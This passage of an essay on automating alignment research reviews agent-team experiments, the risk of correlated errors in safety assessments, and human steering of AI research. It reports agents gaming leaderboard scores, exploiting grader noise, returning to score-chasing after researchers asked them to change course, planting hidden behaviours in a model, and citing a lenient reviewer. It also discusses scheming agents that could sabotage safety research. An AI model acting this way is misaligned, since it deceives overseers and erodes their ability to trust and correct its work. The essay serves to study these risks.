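Sharing results probably makes agents converge faster, but it also helps them find better methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a single run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% with the forum. A team might do better if its agents worked separately at first and shared results later, but neither study tested this.

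*Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) examines seeding in simpler search tasks, where AI systems run several searches for the same answer at once without sharing results between them. The searches tend to begin with nearly identical queries, find overlapping evidence and fail together. Choosing a varied set of first queries raised success by five to seven points on questions that require several linked facts. But a question counted as solved if any one search succeeded, so the system would still have to recognise the right answer among several. Zeng and colleagues found the same selection problem in self-improving agents.

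An experiment could settle most of this by giving the same problem to many teams and varying only the seeds (none, vague or detailed) and when the agents can see each other's results. Until someone does that, vague seeds seem worth using because they take almost no effort, but there is little reason to expect them to keep a team's ideas different for long.

### The benchmark as a framing

In both studies, people decided what to measure before the agents started, so the agents couldn't change the most important part of the framing. Chen and colleagues show how much the results depended on that choice. They set up three teams of eight agents and scored each team on only one jailbreak benchmark, which was different for each team. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and each team raised its own score. But when the researchers tested each winning method on the three other measures of refusal,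 the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

A team could not have discovered this by trying more varied methods, because each team was scored on only one benchmark. The researchers noticed it because they had other tests. Even several benchmarks together have limits. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer. The method in the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the overall winner scored 5.7. Most of the safety gain had therefore come by the middle of the leaderboard, and higher benchmark scores may not have made the model any safer after that. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave the question open.

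In another experiment, closer to what AI companies might want, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, its best dataset had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples. But the agent was working to improve its score in the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

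### What the logs of three projects contained

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, examined what agents were doing while their scores rose. In each project, four to six Claude agents worked for several hours and posted their results to a leaderboard. The team occasionally copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent could give a false answer, so the team didn't rely on this check alone.

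In the first project, agents tried to teach a model some invented concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the agents had stayed focused on the task. But the check-ins showed that several had spent part of their time trying to raise the score in ways that added nothing to the research. With hundreds of log entries to search, someone who already believes a project went well may find evidence that seems to confirm it.

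In the second project, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. The test was accidentally made so easy that the agents got top marks almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and improved their methods until they passed those too. This was the most successful of the three projects. When the team repeated it, the new agents also decided the test was too easy and built harder ones.

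These agents changed what counted as evidence of success, which is part of the framing, without being told to. They could no longer make progress by raising the score, and Arcadia's team thinks this freed them to pursue the purpose of the task. Similarly, in the chess experiment, experts found the shorter checkmate as soon as the familiar one stopped working. The team's explanation is plausible, but one project and one repeat are weak evidence for a general rule.

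In the third project, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed opinions from Claude, and language models graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents were exploiting random variation in the grades. The researchers running the project asked them to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a different draft written by a person. Each time, the agents soon went back to what they had been doing.

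The researchers were partly working against their own original prompt, which told the agents to maximise the score and so conflicted with later requests. The prompt also fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have suggested that honest research wasn't the aim. In a repeat of the project, one agent restarted with a fresh context and began to gather real data from an online forum, but it went back to chasing the score after it lost first place on the leaderboard. The fresh context helped the agent leave a bad approach, but the incentive that had led to that approach remained.

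The repeat also used a different Claude model and ran for longer, but it converged on the same behaviour and the same main piece of evidence. If agents in separate runs make the same choices, a second run is a weak check on the first.

### How good research could support a wrong safety conclusion

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, imagine a company that uses its current AI agents to research whether the next generation is safe. They argue that this research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if the current agents aren't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

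In this argument, the company wants an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. It can't measure this directly without releasing the agent somewhere it could do serious harm. Instead, it has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, judge how much they reveal about the new agent, and combine many such results into one estimate.

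Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like these hard-to-supervise and fuzzy. They have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Steering the research is another example, because someone has to judge whether the whole body of work is broad enough, which is close to judging whether the researchers share a framing.

If people judge alignment research badly, agents that learn from their judgements will make errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find than those in human research, because training for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. In one of their examples, an agent tests a model for scheming with a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name reveals that it is a test. Agents can also produce more work than people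 can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

Other sciences have recovered from errors like these. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. But a company that releases a misaligned system because of an optimistic assessment may not get the chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must be able to do this kind of work reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to.

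The argument is careful, but no experiments test its central claim that automated research will have more hidden errors than human research. People may also respond by trusting AI-generated results less. They would then learn little from a large volume of research, which is wasteful but less dangerous than false confidence.

### How much nine agreeing results are worth

The most original part of the argument is that research can mislead even when each individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk seems very low. But if they all rely on the same theory of how language models acquire their character, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once.

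Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper is certain to look reassuring if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is. After ten independent reassuring papers, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten look reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 2.5%, or 100 times higher.

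An eleventh paper based on the same theory would leave the figure at 2.5%, but one equally strong paper that didn't depend on the theory would halve it. When agents share a framing, one study that doesn't rely on it can therefore be worth more than many additional studies that do.

A standard formula gives a similar result for measurements. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

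variance = [n + n(n − 1)ρ] / n² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With nine independent studies, the variance is 1/9. With a correlation of 0.5, it is

0.5 + 0.5/9 = 0.56.

An average of m independent studies has variance 1/m, so the nine correlated studies, whose average has variance 0.56, are equivalent to only 1/0.56, or 1.8, independent ones. Adding more studies hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below the correlation, ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand studies are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original nine equivalent to five.

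The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of real alignment studies. It could be high, since in the experiments above, agents without seeds converged on self-training and nearly all the sycophancy methods were of one kind. But agents that use the same method can still make different errors, and human researchers share assumptions too. In Bao and colleagues' study, the hypotheses of reasoning models were about as varied as those of human scientists. It is therefore still uncertain whether agents' errors are more correlated than people's.

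Bowkis and colleagues suggest partial remedies. An assessment could include a network, like those safety engineers already draw, that shows which evidence depends on which assumptions. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. These remedies would help with dependencies that someone has noticed, but an assumption that nobody has written down wouldn't appear in the network.

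### The case for automating anyway

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already considered many of these problems and reached a more hopeful conclusion. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, and he expects disaster if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour. He therefore compares the risks of automating this research with those of leaving it to people.

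Carlsmith's target is also fairly modest. He wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could build an alignment MVP first and then have its help.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improves. In normal science, they judge experiments and interpretations, and revise those judgments as new data come in. In conceptual research, they have to decide by thinking and arguing, without an experiment or proof to settle the question. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test it.

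Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, and experiments on AI models are faster and easier to control than most experiments in biology. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic about automating it. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check the conceptual work.

Researchers could test a method of supervision on recent string theory results that an AI system has never seen. Physicists from other fields would use the method to try to reproduce the results with the system's help, and the researchers would compare their answers with the known ones. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them. They could also study how an AI system's behaviour changes from easy problems to harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it will behave on problems people can't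 check.

Carlsmith thinks that scheming AI systems could sabotage the research or hold back their best work, and that companies may not allow enough time or money. He says failure for any of these reasons is "unfortunately plausible".

### Where the two arguments part

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both expect agents to do well where success is easy to measure, and both propose testing supervision methods on problems with known answers. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together.

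They disagree about how much depends on that part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mainly by doing more of the empirical research they already do, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a mistake in fitting the evidence together could be catastrophic even if every individual result is correct. They add that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for, that affect how far the results can be trusted.

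The other disagreement is about evidence from easier tasks. Carlsmith would check whether good behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones, then extrapolate to tasks people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that last step. They are right, but people rely on such extrapolation in other fields, and the case for it gets stronger when it has succeeded many times under varied conditions. The case would still be weak if all the successful tests shared an assumption that fails on the tasks people can't check.

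A LessWrong commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* thinks alignment research might be harder to automate than capabilities research, however much effort people put into it. This is because companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent. Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about the stakes, which is one reason he also wants companies to be able to slow down.

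The two Anthropic studies support the first step of Carlsmith's plan, since agents made rapid progress once people had chosen good measures. They support the second step much less, because neither required agents to decide what to measure or to combine results into a judgement about safety. Agents in the author-graded projects did poorly when they had to make such decisions. The single-benchmark experiment is a small example of what worries Bowkis and colleagues. Scores improved steadily over hundreds of attempts, but a different test showed that almost none of the improvement carried over.

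## Where human steering makes a difference

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem and the measures of success before any agent started. A person can also intervene later, when an agent's results begin to count against its plan. The evidence for these interventions is uneven. For example, researchers have compared teams with different starting directions, but nobody seems to have run the same open-ended project with and without a human review on the second day.

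### Before the agent starts

The wording of a question sets much of an agent's initial framing. The TabPFN question required a contribution that used the model's special features, so an agent that followed it had less reason to explore other directions. In one of Arcadia Impact's projects, the prompt set agents the goal of maximising a score, and later requests to try something new had little effect.

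The wording of a task can also help. The two-rule wording of Wason's number task helped reasoning models find the rule, but that task is short and has a known answer, so applying the result to research projects takes some inference. A person could state the purpose separately from any suggested method and say which constraints are firm. If the hospital writes that it needs to learn of any drop in accuracy within a week, and that the solution doesn't have to be software, the agent doesn't have to guess whether a nurse's weekly check would count.

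The evidence on starting directions is mixed. Vague directions kept one team's ideas varied, while detailed human proposals had no lasting effect in a larger set of teams. In both studies, all the agents on a team worked on the same question, so the directions varied only the method. A person could instead vary the framing by asking one agent to study the model's internals and another to study how the hospital collects its outcomes. The effect of these directions might last longer because the agents would have no shared leaderboard to copy each other from, but this is untested.

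An agent can explain away almost any result after seeing it, so it helps to write down beforehand which result would mean abandoning the approach. Zhang and colleagues' robot-navigation agents did this on their experiment cards. But each card covered one experiment, so it's an inference that a similar rule would make an agent give up a framing.

The rule also needs a reliable test. Suppose the hospital plants drops in accuracy in old data and agrees to discard any signal that detects fewer than half of them. A good signal that detects 70% of drops would fail this test 16% of the time with five planted drops, but less than 1% of the time with forty. The hospital should also say what happens if every signal fails. It could tell the agent to stop proposing signals and list other ways of finding out whether the predictions are right. Otherwise, the agent may write a paper about the failures,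 as the TabPFN agent did.

Allowing "no answer" as an outcome might remove some of the pressure to write that paper. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper from each agent. The case for this change is entirely inferred, and the change could make agents stop even sooner. Both of the main agents in their study already stopped with much of their token budget unused. A person should probably accept "no answer" only if the agent also reports what it tried, how large an effect each test could have detected, and which assumption it would question next.

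### Reviewing at fixed times

The personas agent stopped exploring after five hours and the TabPFN agent after fourteen. A person who reviewed either project after 24 hours would have found that the agent had already chosen its approach, with 96 hours left to change it. A review after 100 hours would have left 20, probably too few for a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues banned early writing as a check, but a subagent could lift the ban.

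The most direct evidence for reviews comes from Arcadia's check-ins, which showed agents drifting from the purpose of a project while the researcher in charge thought they were on task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a human 4–8 hours. This figure doesn't show how often a person rescued an agent from a bad framing, because an intervention can be as small as supplying a missing file, and the tasks might have succeeded anyway.

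Reviewers also need to read the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agents missed problems because they read the coding agent's reports instead, and a busy person could easily make the same mistake. A short review could start by asking which options the agent has dropped since its opening plan, and on what evidence. That question would have revealed the two methods that the personas agent never tried. It would have helped less with the TabPFN agent, which had tested its options and needed new ones.

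### When to order a restart

A person can also set a rule for restarting. Suppose a reviewer rejects 50% of sound projects and 95% of unsound ones, and the project has an even chance of being sound before any review. After k independent rejections,

P(sound | k rejections) = 0.50ᵏ / (0.50ᵏ + 0.95ᵏ).

The chance that the project is sound falls to 34% after one rejection, 22% after two and 13% after three. Restarting after three rejections would stop 86% of unsound projects, but also 12.5% of sound ones.

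Three reviews by the same model are not independent, even in separate sessions. Copies of a model have the same training, so if the model wrongly believes that a certain method can't work, all three reviews are likely to contain that mistake. Suppose that half the time a shared belief makes every copy vote the same way, and the rest of the time the copies judge independently. The table gives the chance that the project is sound after different numbers of rejections.

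| Rejections | Independent reviewers | Copies that share a verdict half the time | Copies that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 22% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24% | 34% |

With these numbers, ten rejections by copies of one model are weaker evidence than two by independent reviewers. A model from another company or a person from another field would probably add more evidence than another copy, though models from different companies may learn some of the same mistakes from similar training text.

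All these percentages depend on how often the reviewer rejects good work. The referee in the shadow evaluations never recommended acceptance, and if it would have rejected every project, its verdicts are not evidence about the quality of the two it reviewed. Before relying on such a rule, a laboratory could give the reviewer some projects that experts consider sound and some with known flaws, and count how many of each it rejects.

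This reviewer accepts sound projects ten times as often as unsound ones, so one independent acceptance after three rejections would raise the chance that the project is sound from 13% back to 59%. An agent that can pick its own reviewers could therefore get around the rule by finding a lenient one. Both agents in the shadow evaluations cited the lenient Stanford reviewer in their final reports, so the person should choose the reviewers.

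Even when the current paper has only a 13% chance of being sound, whether to restart depends on the chance of finishing a new approach in time. If the current paper is nearly finished and a new approach has a 50% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being finished in time, restarting gives a 20% chance of a good result and is the better choice. If the chance of finishing in time is only 20%, restarting gives a 10% chance, which is worse than 13%, so the agent should finish the current paper and report its weakness.

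The AgentRewind experiments support telling agents to restart on engineering tasks, where agents that restarted eventually overtook those that continued. The benefit for open research questions is only inferred. What the person changes along with the context also matters, since one of Arcadia's agents restarted with the same leaderboard and later went back to chasing the score.

### How laboratories divide the work now

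AI companies have started to publish figures on how they divide work between agents and people. OpenAI's September report sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

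OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over, which is also a kind of steering.

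*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A person with little time for reviews could spend it on the kinds of work where agents fail most.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are the researchers' impressions of their own work, but they are evidence that agents can contribute ideas as well as carry out other people's.

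Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person still supplied at least part of the framing. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude.

OpenAI's percentage is a success rate on delegated tasks, while Anthropic's is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time. Neither measures how often a person changed the question.

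Faster progress isn't good evidence on this point either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times the previous pace when it includes models from other companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

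*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

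Random assignment makes it less likely that the better participants chose the better model. However, both models in the pilot had a person's help, so the comparison measures the value of a better model, not the value of the person. The task also set running time as the measure of success, so nobody had to decide whether it was the right thing to improve.

### Whether a model could do the steering

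METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that models can't yet judge research directions as well as an expert. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. This is a training difficulty rather than a permanent limit, so models may get better at steering as developers find ways to reward it. A model that matched an expert's judgment could review every project at any hour.

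A laboratory could test a model's judgement by asking it to choose between pairs of research proposals that experts have already compared. The test would need a lot of pairs because, with only 100, a model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so a score of 60% would be barely distinguishable from luck.

Errors of judgement add up when a project depends on several choices. Suppose a laboratory uses a knockout contest to choose among eight proposals, so the best one has to win three pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the better proposal wins each one 60% of the time, the laboratory picks the best proposal 22% of the time. This rises to 51% if the better proposal wins each comparison 80% of the time. Choosing at random would give 12.5%.

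A model could match the experts and still choose badly. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer hypotheses that resemble their own work, and experts who share that preference might mark down a good reframing. A model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right, but a score near chance would give no reason to think its choices were better than the experts'.

A model can still do part of the job. The AI referee in the shadow evaluations found real faults, even though its verdicts were too lenient. Software could count the rejections and start a new session without any research taste. People would then mainly need to choose the reviewers, set the threshold and decide whether the new framing is worth the remaining budget. Nobody has tested this division of labour on a whole research project.

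### What people get wrong

People have fixed habits too, including in how they use AI. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, asked 450 people to use ChatGPT for one of six decision-making tasks, on topics such as public safety and diet, and compared their prior expectations with their behaviour. People with a lot of search engine experience kept writing structured queries and hardly changed them. Those who often used virtual assistants tended to give short commands, while frequent ChatGPT users adjusted their approach more often.

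The participants were crowdworkers, and the study looked at prompting habits, which are very different from the framing of a research project. It also found only that these habits were associated with experience, so experience may not have caused them. The more useful finding for steering is that participants wrote more detailed and more varied prompts when ChatGPT failed to meet their expectations. An agent that reports its work honestly in a tidy paper on a narrow question may not disappoint anyone enough to rethink the question. This is one reason to review at fixed times and not only when something looks wrong.

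The agent can also influence the person who is meant to correct it. Wang and colleagues suggest that confident advice from a model that has locked onto one option could lead its user to commit to that option too early or stop checking alternatives. They didn't test this on people, but they propose comparing a biased adviser with a randomised one. Before reading the agent's conclusions, a reviewer can reduce the risk by writing down what they would try next.

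Review is slow as well. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October. A researcher who did nothing but review for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

METR (2026) describes the same pressure in notes from a three-person game about working with much more capable agents. People spent all their time understanding results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was near the limit. METR tentatively suggests that agents with a time horizon 17 times longer would make an organisation only three times faster. If that relationship held, each doubling of the horizon would make the organisation about 31% faster. These are guesses from a game, but they illustrate how human attention could become the bottleneck.

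Even mathematical results, which are either right or wrong, take time to check. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. When an empirical project has the wrong framing, there is no comparable error for a reviewer to find.

A person's ideas can also narrow the search, although they can help too, as when a researcher's stored preferences produced Zhang and colleagues' most successful approach. If the same person gives every agent its starting ideas, reviews every project and writes the criteria for success, the whole team may share that person's assumptions, much as copies of one model share theirs. It would be safer to divide these jobs among people from different fields, like those in the laboratory that Dunbar watched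 solve its filter problem in a single meeting.

The person who orders the restart should preferably not be the one who chose the original direction. In Staw's investment experiment, students gave a failing division more money if they had picked it themselves.
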